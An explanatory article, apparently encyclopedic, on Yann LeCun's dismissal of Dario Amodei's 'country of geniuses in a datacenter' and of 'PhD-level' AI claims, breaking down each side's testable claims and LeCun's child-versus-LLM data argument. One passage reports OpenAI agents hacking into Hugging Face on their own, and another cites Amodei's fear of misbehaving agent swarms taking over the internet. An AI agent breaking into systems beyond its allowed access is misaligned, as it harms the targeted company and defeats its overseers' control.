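# Yann LeCun's rejection of the "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

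## What LeCun said, when he said it, and whom he was answering

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to soon become what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge workforce of AI systems, each more able than a Nobel Prize winner. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, calls the idea nonsense. He is almost as dismissive of AI companies' more modest promise that using their current products is like consulting an expert with a doctorate. He thinks these products have enormous memories but cannot invent solutions to new problems.

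On 30 September 2026 the Spanish technology site Xataka quoted LeCun on both points. It translated "complete BS", his description of the country of geniuses, as "una completa tontería" ("complete nonsense"). Xataka named the Big Technology Podcast as its source but gave no date for the interview, which was eighteen months old. Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025) came out on 19 March 2025. The transcript and the podcast's Audible listing both give that date, and Kim (2025) copied the episode's summary to a blog, under the same title, two days later.

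LeCun's old remarks were already recirculating before Xataka picked them up. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reproduces a 25 September post on X that repeats them, also without their date. Two months later, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT Home, presented another undated clip from X as a recent interview. The dates matter because the models changed so much in between. LeCun's remarks include both descriptions of the AI of March 2025, which could have been fair then and wrong by September 2026, and forecasts, which can only be tested as time passes.

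### The two men and what each has to gain

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. His best-known contribution is the convolutional neural network, which much of computer vision uses. He joined Facebook in 2013 to set up its AI research lab and later became chief AI scientist of its parent company, Meta. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. AMI Labs builds world models, systems that predict how a situation will change, including after an action. LeCun says world models are the way to reach human-level AI and that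 language models cannot get there.

Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which sells the Claude language models. Anthropic is worth more when more people believe that such models will soon outdo Nobel laureates, and Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out that the company is close to selling shares to the public. Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) reports that LeCun made the general point himself in May 2026, when he said that the heads of AI companies have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell."

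LeCun has a commercial interest too, since AMI Labs would lose much of its reason to exist if language models reached human level on their own. But AMI Labs did not exist in March 2025. LeCun then worked for Meta, which was building its own language models and spending heavily to serve them, while he told the public that the technology had a low ceiling. This suggests he was sincere but doesn't prove it, because his group at Meta was already working on the rival design. Amodei's record is similarly mixed. Euronews' *Le PDG d'Anthropic Dario Amodei appelle les groupes d'IA à ralentir* (2026) reports that he called on his own industry to slow down in September 2026. LeCun suspects that such warnings help large firms write rules that keep out small ones, but Perfil notes that he still calls Amodei honest.

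### Language models, briefly

The dispute is about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that turn an input into an output. Its input is text, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word. During training, software compares the network's prediction with the token that really follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. On the podcast, LeCun put the total at between 10 and 100 trillion, roughly all the text on the public internet. To write an answer, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers usually train the network further, on example answers and people's ratings,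 so that it answers a question instead of continuing it.

Scaling means improving such a model with more data, computation and parameters without changing its basic design. For some years it brought fairly predictable gains, and much of the confidence in the industry is based on it.

By March 2025 developers were also building reasoning models and agents. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out long working before it answers, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a program that checks mathematical proofs. It issues a command, takes in the result and issues the next one. LeCun's most quoted sentence uses the word "just", so it is fair to ask whether a reasoning model working as an agent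 is still "just" a scaled-up LLM.

### The interview of March 2025

Alex Kantrowitz, the podcast's host, began with a question from another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked why generative AI had more or less memorised all written human knowledge but made no discoveries by connecting what it knew. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person with that much knowledge would notice, for instance, that a drug for one disease ought to work on another. LeCun replied that one should expect such discoveries from AI but not from LLMs, which "in their purest form" cannot invent new things.

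Kantrowitz then brought up a post by Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wolf had written that an "Einstein in a data center" would have to ask questions nobody else had thought of or dared to ask. LeCun responded by splitting invention into abilities that can be tested separately. He thought LLMs were very good at retrieval, which means producing an answer that is already in the training data, possibly reworded or recombined. He said they were "not good" at problem solving, which means solving a problem someone else has posed when no solution is already available. They were even worse, he said, at problem finding, which means choosing or framing a question worth answering, and which he considers the hardest part of research. He expected machines to manage both problem solving and problem finding eventually, perhaps with an LLM as the component that puts their thoughts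 into words.

LeCun also addressed reasoning models. He said that letting an LLM write out its working helps "to some extent" but does not produce real reasoning. For many problems, he argued, reasoning requires search, which means generating candidate solutions and testing them until one meets the stated conditions, and an LLM has no internal mechanism for this. Engineers can add one by having the model produce many answers and a separate program pick the good one. LeCun compared this to writing software by generating instructions more or less at random and keeping whatever runs. He also said that everybody was talking about agents but nobody knew how to build them, except by repeating plans already in the training data. So the 2025 claim covers more than plain text predictors, though the phrase "in their purest form" may allow some exceptions.

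On the Big Technology Podcast, Kantrowitz listed recent investments, including $6.6 billion in OpenAI and $3.5 billion in Anthropic, and asked whether investors were paying for a method that was past its peak. LeCun replied that human-level AI will not come from "just scaling up LLMs" and would not arrive within two years, whatever "some of my more adventurous colleagues" might say. He did not name Amodei, but he then used Amodei's phrase, calling the idea of a country of geniuses in a data center "complete BS". He said we might instead get a system that has taken in so much data that it can answer any question a reasonable person would ask. It would feel like having a PhD sitting next to you, he said, but it would actually be "a system with a gigantic memory and retrieval ability", unable to invent solutions to new problems, "which is really what a PhD is." (These quotations come from a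 machine transcript, and a second machine transcript differs only in small words.)

Xataka omits the two-year limit, which runs out in March 2027. It also turns LeCun's sentence about the PhD, a guess about future systems softened with a "maybe", into a plain description of present ones. Xataka then contrasts his words with statements made after he spoke. It cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comparing GPT-5, released in August 2025, to an expert "at PhD level". It also quotes Amodei asking readers, in a January 2026 essay, to imagine 50 million people more capable than any Nobel laureate.

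Xataka's account also gives little sense of how much LeCun conceded. He called LLMs amazing and "very useful". He defended the spending on data centres, most of which, at least at Meta, was going into running models for users. Meta hoped to have a billion people using its assistant by the end of the year, and serving them would require the computers even if no better design arrived within three years. His warning was for people who had invested in a company on the promise that more data and "a few tricks" would produce human-level or PhD-level AI. He said systems of a new design, able to solve new problems without being trained on them, would not be practical within three years but might be in "three to five", between March 2028 and March 2030. He expected them to come from researchers all over the world, and said anyone who put 5 billion into a five-person startup claiming to have the secret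 would be making a huge mistake. A year later, he had his own startup with a billion dollars to spend.

### What he has said since

LeCun has not taken any of this back. In a podcast in December 2025, he dismissed the idea that training LLMs alone could lead to superintelligence. Agenda Digitale's *AMI Labs* quotes him in Italian as calling it "una sciocchezza totale" (total nonsense). At Davos the following month, he said LLMs succeed because "language is easy", while the physical world is not, according to Fortune (2026). In a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, he again used the phrase "complete BS", this time to describe an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars depending on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence.

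His timetable had not shortened by then. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying that researchers might be convinced within five years, "at the very best", that they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. This target is higher than the one he set on the podcast, so the two forecasts do not strictly conflict.

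Amodei's phrase came up again on 17 June 2026, when LeCun spoke with the journalist Steven Levy at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. According to Observer, LeCun said there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year". Taken alone, this is a much weaker claim than his 2025 one, because it rules out nothing after 2027. But he went further in the same conversation. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through LLMs, though Observer reports that he also allowed that better language models could be one way past the limits of current systems, if "kind of a slow way". He also conceded that LLMs are superhuman at translation and at some coding. Their coding ability is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only retrieve, unless every program people ask for is already in their training data.

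LeCun's closest remarks to the old quotation in September 2026, the month of the Xataka article, came in a lecture at Sciences Po in Paris on the 16th, where he responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) quotes him, in French, calling LLMs "very limited" and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He added that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge one day, but not in the next three years. Alliancy reports no remark about geniuses or doctorates. Xataka therefore got the substance of his opinion that month about right, but got his words and their targets wrong.

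LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" and "crazy" in an interview published in Fortune on 1 October, but the interview is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he was talking about the danger that AI might wipe out humanity and about Amodei's ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with that danger, rather than about what LLMs can do. On LLMs, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) summarises him as expecting world models to gradually take over their leading role.

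One exchange in the interview does bear on capability, perhaps more than LeCun intended. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face on their own. LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and said the agents were doing what people had asked of them. He may be right about the cause. But agents that can break into another company's systems are much more capable than anything he thought people knew how to build in March 2025. He has since argued on different grounds. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that when Elon Musk greeted an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as superintelligence in November 2026, LeCun responded by asking about self-driving cars.

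## What each side claims, in parts that can be tested

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a self-driving car test very different abilities. Whether either counts for or against Amodei or LeCun depends on what each man predicted. Amodei wrote his prediction as a definition, while LeCun made his claims in conversation and combined several of them in a single answer.

### Amodei's six properties

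Amodei introduced the country of geniuses in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 about the good that AI could do. He called the technology "powerful AI" and gave it six properties, which he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
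2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, and it does all this better than the most capable humans.
3. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
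5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or cooperate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

The requirement about remote work is stricter than the one about intelligence. Amodei expects the AI to be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, but to outdo the best humans at every task a person can do through a computer. An AI that proved famous theorems would still fall short of his definition if it used spreadsheets poorly or lost track of its work after an hour.

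Amodei does not list the ability to choose which problems to work on. Unsolved theorems and difficult programs are usually tasks someone else has posed. But scientists often win Nobel Prizes for asking a good question, so an AI that was better at science than a laureate would presumably also have to be good at choosing problems.

The 50 million geniuses that Xataka quoted come from the January 2026 essay, where Amodei asks the reader to imagine advising a government on national security when such a country suddenly appears. He describes them as "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", which goes well beyond his definition. He is also imprecise about their speed, saying AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than people but giving the country only a tenfold advantage. He admits that the analogy is imperfect. The six properties are a better standard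 for judging his forecast.

### Amodei's dates

Amodei's 2024 forecast was 2026 at the earliest, possibly later, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, a blog post about the essay. He remembered a firmer forecast when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he recalled having said 2026, maybe 2027, and called this a hunch that could be off by a year or two. Patel also reminded him that Anthropic had predicted late 2026 or early 2027.

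In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei saw "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. He based this on AI's steady improvement over a decade and on the fact that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. He conceded that the trend might not continue. He also said that many effects on society could come a few years after the technology, so an unchanged economy would not prove that powerful AI had not arrived.

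Amodei told Patel there was a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years, though later in the conversation he said 95% or 99%. He also had a hunch, held with about 50% confidence, that it would arrive in one to two years, "maybe more like one to three". He said that it did not exist yet and that everyone in Washington would know if it did.

He stopped at 90% for two reasons. He set aside about 5% for disasters such as an invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Another 5% was for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method. He was nearly certain that AI would master these tasks too, because he already saw skills carrying over from work that a computer can check. But his remaining doubt was about the kind of work that LeCun considers hardest.

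In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a country of geniuses was likely if scaling kept bringing predictable gains for another year or two. By September he was more worried about the speed of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over the internet. This forecast is about one dangerous ability, which an AI could have without meeting the other conditions for powerful AI.

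Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, dates the September essay to the 12th and describes it as a change of mind, because in January Amodei had thought it basically impossible to slow down while authoritarian states kept going. If companies do slow down, his forecast will be harder to score, since a missed date could mean that the technology stalled or only that its makers held it back. In his most recent statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", which is a weaker claim than saying that one system has all six properties.

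### The PhD-level claim

AI companies were comparing their models to people with doctorates before LeCun gave his interview. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it said an upcoming version performed about as well as PhD students on hard test questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The claim was fairly modest, and anyone with the questions could check it.

The claims got bigger in the summer of 2025. In July, Elon Musk presented Grok 4, a model from his company xAI, as better than PhD level in every academic subject. He added that it had not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics, but he thought that was only a matter of time. In August, at the launch of GPT-5, Sam Altman said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Amodei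 made a similar but more cautious comparison early in 2026, when he told Patel that models had gone from smart high-school student to smart college student and were "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff", and that they had gone further in programming.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, in September 2025 that it was nonsense to call current systems "PhD intelligences". He said they had some abilities at that level, but not in every area, and that a chatbot could still make simple mistakes in high-school mathematics if the user worded a question in a certain way. Hassabis was criticising his competitors, but Google sells the same sort of model, so he had little to gain by lowering expectations.

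Hassabis objected that the models were uneven, which developers might fix by making them more reliable. A model that made no embarrassing mistakes would satisfy him on this point, but it would not resolve LeCun's objection that the models could not invent, however good their answers were.

### Where LeCun's three skills come from

LeCun divided research into retrieval, problem solving and problem finding while answering questions about two other people's ideas. One was Patel's complaint that AI had memorised nearly everything and discovered nothing. Kantrowitz told LeCun that Patel had raised it a couple of months earlier, but Patel had used the wording much earlier than that, when he put the complaint to Amodei in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023).

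In 2023, Amodei agreed that AI had made no big discoveries. He told Patel that the models had ordinary creativity, enough to write a sonnet in the style of a given novelist, and that they knew far more than people do. But he said they weren't yet skilled enough to put that knowledge together. He thought they were close to managing it, particularly in biology, where a discovery may depend more on knowing many facts than on finding a formula. LeCun described language models in much the same way in 2025, as having plenty of memory and too little skill, but he disagreed with Amodei's expectation that scaling would supply the skill.

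In February 2025, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted Patel's question. *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reports that Patel had still not heard a good answer. The blog's author had joked in 2023 that the models had probably made discoveries and nobody had asked them, but by 2025 he was less sure.

LeCun's other starting point was Wolf's post *The Einstein AI model*, which argues against Amodei's hope that AI could pack a century of scientific progress into five to ten years. Wolf thought that if current trends continued, we would get "a country of yes-men on servers". He had been an excellent student who could guess what examiners would ask, but when he started a PhD he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who could invent only rather useless variations on what was already in books. He concluded that the most important skill in science is asking questions that go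 against what one has learned, and that a genius is not a good student scaled up.

Wolf's examples of this are Copernicus, Einstein's theory of special relativity and CRISPR. He says biologists had regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and that 25 years passed before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. This is wrong, because researchers noticed the CRISPR sequences in 1987 but did not show they worked as an immune system until 2007, five years before Doudna and Charpentier's paper. CRISPR is therefore a better example of scientists quickly finding a use for a new result than of someone doubting an old belief.

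Wolf's criticism of AI tests is stronger. He points out that hard exams such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath have definite, known answers, so they reward the talent that made him a good student. He proposes hiding a recent discovery from a model and seeing whether it starts to ask the right questions. He admits that this is difficult because developers train models on nearly everything people have written. The test would require a model whose training data stopped before the discovery.

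Wolf also expected AI to soon produce at least one mathematical proof that people would find much more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but he said this would not change his mind. He would still call it the work of a straight-A student, as he did "move 37", a move in a 2016 match that made an AI program famous for its creativity at the board game Go. He wrote that an Einstein would have invented Go. Three months later he repeated the argument at VivaTech, telling Fortune (2025) that language models give plausible answers but lack the creativity to ask original scientific questions.

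LeCun used memory to explain Wolf's contrast between answering and asking questions. On the Big Technology Podcast, he compared these skills to types of people. He added that turning a question into equations may take yet another skill, and that the person who writes the equations is not always the one who solves them. Someone else, he said, may remember a hundred-year-old textbook with solutions to similar equations.

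Retrieval and problem solving are hard to tell apart from the outside, because someone who remembers an old method and adapts it to a new problem has done both. If every recombination of known ideas counts as retrieval, no result could prove LeCun wrong, since mathematicians also build proofs out of known parts. A fair test has to go by the result. If someone has posed a problem with no existing solution to look up, and a model finds one, it has solved a problem in the sense LeCun meant.

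LeCun spoke of Wolf as an ally, but they disagree about problem solving. Wolf compares AI to a student who can answer every question, while LeCun says that LLMs are bad at new problems even when someone else has chosen them. If an LLM produced an original proof of an old conjecture, it would refute LeCun's claim but not Wolf's. Wolf is also less absolute about the future, since he says only that AI will bring no scientific revolutions until developers find a way to reward AI for questioning what it knows.

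### LeCun's denial in four parts

LeCun's best-known answer on the podcast contains four separate claims. Any of them could be right while another is wrong.

LeCun claims that nobody will reach human-level AI by scaling LLMs alone. This is the most important part of his denial and the hardest to test, because it is unclear what "alone" rules out. Amodei uses "scaling" broadly. He told Patel that his view had not changed since 2017, when he wrote that progress depends on a few ingredients, including computation, the amount and variety of data, the length of training and a goal that keeps working as the system grows. Predicting the next token is one such goal, and reinforcement learning provides another. Amodei therefore counts reasoning models as a success for scaling. LeCun described such models as LLMs with something extra bolted on, and he could say the same of any later system that added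 a search procedure or a new kind of memory. Both men might therefore see the same human-level system as evidence that they were right.

LeCun did not define "human level" either. He said the missing ability was handling a new situation with little or no training, as people do when they learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours. This explains why he responded to a mathematical proof by asking about cars.

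He also claims that human-level AI will not arrive within two years, a prediction that can be more or less settled in March 2027. It is unclear whether the deadline also applies to the country of geniuses. In the Big Technology Podcast transcript, LeCun gives the two-year limit for human-level AI, then dismisses the country of geniuses without repeating the limit. He may have meant that it wouldn't exist by 2027, or that language models would never produce it. His June 2026 statement that LLMs offer no path to human-level intelligence fits the second, stronger meaning.

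LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot invent is the easiest of the four to refute, because one clear counterexample is enough, such as a model writing a proof with no outside help. If a separate program first discards thousands of failed attempts, he could give that program some of the credit. But he had dismissed this kind of search as inefficient, so a great result from it would still count against him. The human contribution matters too, since a mathematician who supplies the main idea has done the inventing.

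Finally, he claims that a model with a huge memory is not a PhD. The dispute is partly about what "PhD" means, since LeCun takes it to imply invention, while the companies are mostly promising expert answers. A customer who wants a contract explained or a blood test interpreted does not need an expert who has discovered anything. High exam scores support the companies' claim but are almost no evidence against LeCun's. LeCun also idealizes people with doctorates. Judging by his account of himself, Wolf would have struggled to meet LeCun's standard as a PhD student.

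### Where the two men talk past each other

Amodei's forecast does not require powerful AI to be an LLM. In his definition, it is "likely similar to today's LLMs in form", but it could use a different architecture, involve several interacting models, or be trained differently. If LeCun's company built a country of geniuses with world models in 2028, Amodei's forecast would have come true slightly late, and LeCun would have been right that scaling LLMs was not the way to get there.

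Their dates also mean that they could both be right. Amodei's hunch of one to three years, counted from early 2026, covers early 2027 to early 2029, and nearly all of that period comes after LeCun's two-year limit. LeCun thought that systems of a new design might be practical from 2028. Much of the disagreement is about which design will succeed, which matters far more to investors in either man's company than to someone wondering whether such machines are coming.

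They also disagree about whether physical skill matters. LeCun argues that people picture a cube turning or plan how to build a table without using words, and he believes that real reasoning works this way. Amodei expects powerful AI to control robots through a computer, but he doesn't require it to have a body, so a robot's failure to clear a table is not direct evidence against powerful AI. LeCun thinks the failure matters because a system that cannot predict what objects will do also lacks something it needs for planning and science. He could be right about robots and wrong about science, and the recent results in mathematics make that look likely for at least one field.

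LeCun judges a system partly by how it learns, while Amodei judges it by what it can do afterwards. Amodei accepted that models need trillions of tokens while people learn from far fewer words. He called this a genuine puzzle but guessed that it probably did not matter.

Neither man has said much about the other's main point. In his answer on the podcast, LeCun did not discuss the millions of copies, their speed or their ability to cooperate, the features that would make the geniuses a country. Amodei names LeCun in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, but the footnote is about whether AI could turn against people, not what LLMs can learn.

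Amodei and LeCun disagree about whether existing methods can produce a country of geniuses. Amodei told Patel that large-scale training, together with a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it, "may just be enough". He said he didn't know for sure, and Anthropic was also working on models that keep learning on the job. LeCun says there is "absolutely no way". He is much more certain than Amodei, so evidence that would only slightly change Amodei's estimate could refute LeCun's claim.

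| Claim | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Amodei: AI with all six properties could exist as early as 2026 | One system that passes tests of all six, including weeks of unsupervised work and cooperation among very many copies |
| AI companies: using a model is like consulting a PhD-level expert | Blind comparisons with experts on unpublished questions, including easy ones that catch careless errors |
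| LeCun: scaling LLMs alone will not reach human level | Against him: an LLM of the present basic design that matches people across the board. For him: a long stall despite more computation, or a rival design that overtakes LLMs |
| LeCun: human-level AI will not arrive by March 2027 | The state of AI on that date, judged by a test of human level that both sides accept |
| LeCun: LLMs cannot invent | For problem solving: solutions to open problems, with a record of human help and a check that the answer was not already available. For problem finding: questions chosen by a model that specialists find worth pursuing |
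| LeCun: a model is not a PhD | Months of original research by a model, from choosing the question to defending the result, compared with the work of doctoral students |

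## Theory: how much can be learned from text

LeCun's best-known argument against relying on text compares a chatbot with a small child. He gave it on the Big Technology Podcast after dismissing the country of geniuses. A typical LLM learns from about 30 trillion tokens, he said, and each token is about 3 bytes (one byte stores one English letter). That makes 90 trillion bytes, which he rounded up to 100 trillion (10¹⁴). A person reading 12 hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read that much text.

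He then took a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours. Each optic nerve carries roughly 1 megabyte, or a million bytes, per second from the eye to the brain, so the two together have delivered:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun concluded that the child has taken in "as much data as the biggest LLMs", and that AI will not reach human level by training on text alone because text is "just not a rich enough source of information".

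Xataka reported in September 2026 that the child takes in more data than the model. LeCun didn't say this on the podcast, but he has said it elsewhere. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, the slides for a lecture at New York University, LeCun (2025) estimates 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the model, and concludes that the child "has seen more data than an LLM". The estimates are too rough for the difference to be meaningful. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in 2026, he again called the amounts about equal, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

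The slides also contain a small error. The reading time they give, 450,000 years at 250 words a minute, is right only if every token is a whole word. With the slides' own figure of 20 trillion words, the reading time is about 300,000 years.

The calculation changed much more between 2024 and 2025. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, gives an earlier version in which the child has taken in far more data than the language model.

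| | March 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to train a large LLM | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Flow through both optic nerves | 20 megabytes per second | 2 megabytes per second |
| Data a four-year-old has seen | about 10¹⁵ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child compared with LLM | about 50 times as much | about the same |

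The newer figure for the optic nerves is the better one. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, checked the 2024 number and found an estimate nearer 2 megabytes per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research that measured signals in a guinea pig's retina and scaled them up to a human's, giving about 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) per second for each eye.

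Within a year the child's lead in data fell from fifty-fold to almost nothing, but LeCun's conclusion stayed the same, so his case must rest mainly on something other than the number of bytes.

### What the comparison proves

Equal byte totals for text and four years of sight don't show that more can be learned from sight. LeCun also needs the premise that the child learns something from sight that the model does not learn from text. His example is basic physics. In their first months, from perhaps 10¹³ bytes, babies learn that objects fall and still exist when hidden. He thinks LLMs have no comparable understanding, despite having ten times as much data.

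In an earlier conversation, LeCun had Kantrowitz ask ChatGPT what happens to a sheet of paper held level in both hands when the left hand lets go. ChatGPT answered that the paper would float towards the left hand, which LeCun attributed to people rarely writing about such things. When Kantrowitz repeated the question in March 2025, ChatGPT correctly answered that the left side would drop. LeCun suggested that OpenAI might have trained the model on that very question, and said there would always be countless others it had not covered. He could have been right, but this explanation fits both correct and wrong answers, so testing it would take a large set of new questions.

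The calculation is stronger evidence that text is in shorter supply than video. LeCun pointed out that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour, whereas he put all the text on the public internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A developer who wants a hundred times more data can find it in video but not in text written by people.

The choice of a four-year-old is also awkward for an argument about geniuses, because four-year-olds don't do science. They need about twenty more years to earn a doctorate, and they spend much of that time reading, listening and talking. LeCun has good reason to think that sight teaches children about objects, but that doesn't show that a mathematician or a biologist needs to have learned about them by sight.

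### Redundant video, blind children and evolution

Much of the data passing through the optic nerve is repetitive. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing. The forum post's guess was therefore that the real information content was orders of magnitude lower than LeCun's total.

The total also depends heavily on where one measures. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10⁹ bits per second for everything that reaches the senses and about 10 bits per second for everything a person does. Over 16,000 hours, the sensory rate comes to 7 × 10¹⁵ bytes and the lower rate to 72 megabytes. Other researchers accept the lower rate for deliberate thought but dispute it for unconscious control of movement. None of these figures, including LeCun's, measures how much a child learns.

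LeCun agrees that video is redundant but replies, in The Next Web's summary, that it is dense with information about how the world works. Some redundancy is necessary, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to predict. But a learner gains little from seeing the same regularity a million times, so his reply supports learning from video but not using its byte count to measure how much can be learned from it.

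People born blind are a more serious problem for the calculation, because they receive none of the visual data yet become lawyers, mathematicians and scientists. LeCun seemed to anticipate this on the podcast when he said that the child takes in its data "through vision or touch for that matter". But the estimates that Xie and Alanwar collected put touch at about 10⁶ bits per second and hearing at 10⁵, against 10⁷ for vision. The figure for touch dates from the 1980s, and nobody has produced a better one. If it is roughly right, a blind four-year-old has received about 8 × 10¹² bytes through touch and hearing, which is less than a tenth of what LeCun's typical LLM gets from text but evidently enough to learn that objects fall.

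Blind people also learn a lot about the visible world from language. According to Xie and Alanwar, their judgments of the shape, size and texture of animals largely match those of sighted people, and the two groups differ most on colour. Blind adults also share sighted people's understanding of why objects have the colours they do. But a blind child still picks things up, drops them, bumps into furniture and notices the result, while an LLM trained only on text has no such experience. The evidence from blind people therefore undermines LeCun's arithmetic but not his belief that a mind needs some experience of the world.

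Perhaps children learn quickly because of the brain they are born with, and not because video is such a good source. Natural selection shaped the structure of that brain over hundreds of millions of years, while an LLM starts as a network of random numbers.

LeCun maintains that infants learn physics from experience. In a conversation with James Manyika of Google, published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that most six-month-olds do not yet expect every object to fall, while ten-month-olds do. In between, babies in highchairs throw toy after toy on the floor and watch. The size of the genome also supports his view. Its roughly 3 billion letters could store at most about 750 megabytes, so babies cannot inherit much detailed knowledge. But 750 megabytes could easily hold instructions for a very good way of learning. If LLMs lack such a way of learning, the fault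 is in their design, as LeCun also believes, and better algorithms might learn much more from the same text.

### Text as a record of thought

Lex Fridman raised another objection with LeCun in 2024, saying that language is already compressed and may contain enough wisdom for a machine to build a model of the world from it. A child can watch thousands of things fall without working out the law of gravity, but a textbook can state it in one line because people spent centuries observing and working it out. An LLM gets the result from the text without repeating that work.

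The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* describes a theory of how a model could learn about the world from text. Predicting how a sentence about a dropped glass will end is easier with a representation of glasses, floors and what happens when they collide, so training on the next token may produce a model of the world as a by-product. Supporters of the theory cite LLMs' performance on tests and the similarity of the internal representations that large models converge on. Xie and Alanwar report that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. They also cite an experiment in which learning from text evidently helped a model find patterns in pictures: trained mainly on text, it compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format.

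LeCun replied to Fridman that language is only "a very approximate representation" of what people perceive and imagine, and that most human knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world. He acknowledged that philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about this. In an interview quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he called language "basically a serialized version of our thoughts", laid out one piece after another. This description supports his critics a little, because a machine might have to reproduce much of the thinking behind such a record to predict it well enough.

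Xie and Alanwar take a position between the two. They compare language to a codebook in which each word points to an entry, and the reader fills in the entry from experience. Text contains the words and the relations between them, so a model can learn from it that crimson is closer to scarlet than to navy, but not what any of these colors looks like.

Evidence from people with severe aphasia also supports LeCun's view that people can think without words. Some people who have lost most of their language through brain damage can still do algebra and reason about what others believe. But they presumably learned algebra through language before the damage, so this evidence does not rule out that a machine could learn to reason from text.

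If the codebook account is right, learning only from text should handicap a machine most in tasks like loading a dishwasher and much less in mathematics, which mostly studies things people have defined in writing.

### Predicting pixels, and JEPA

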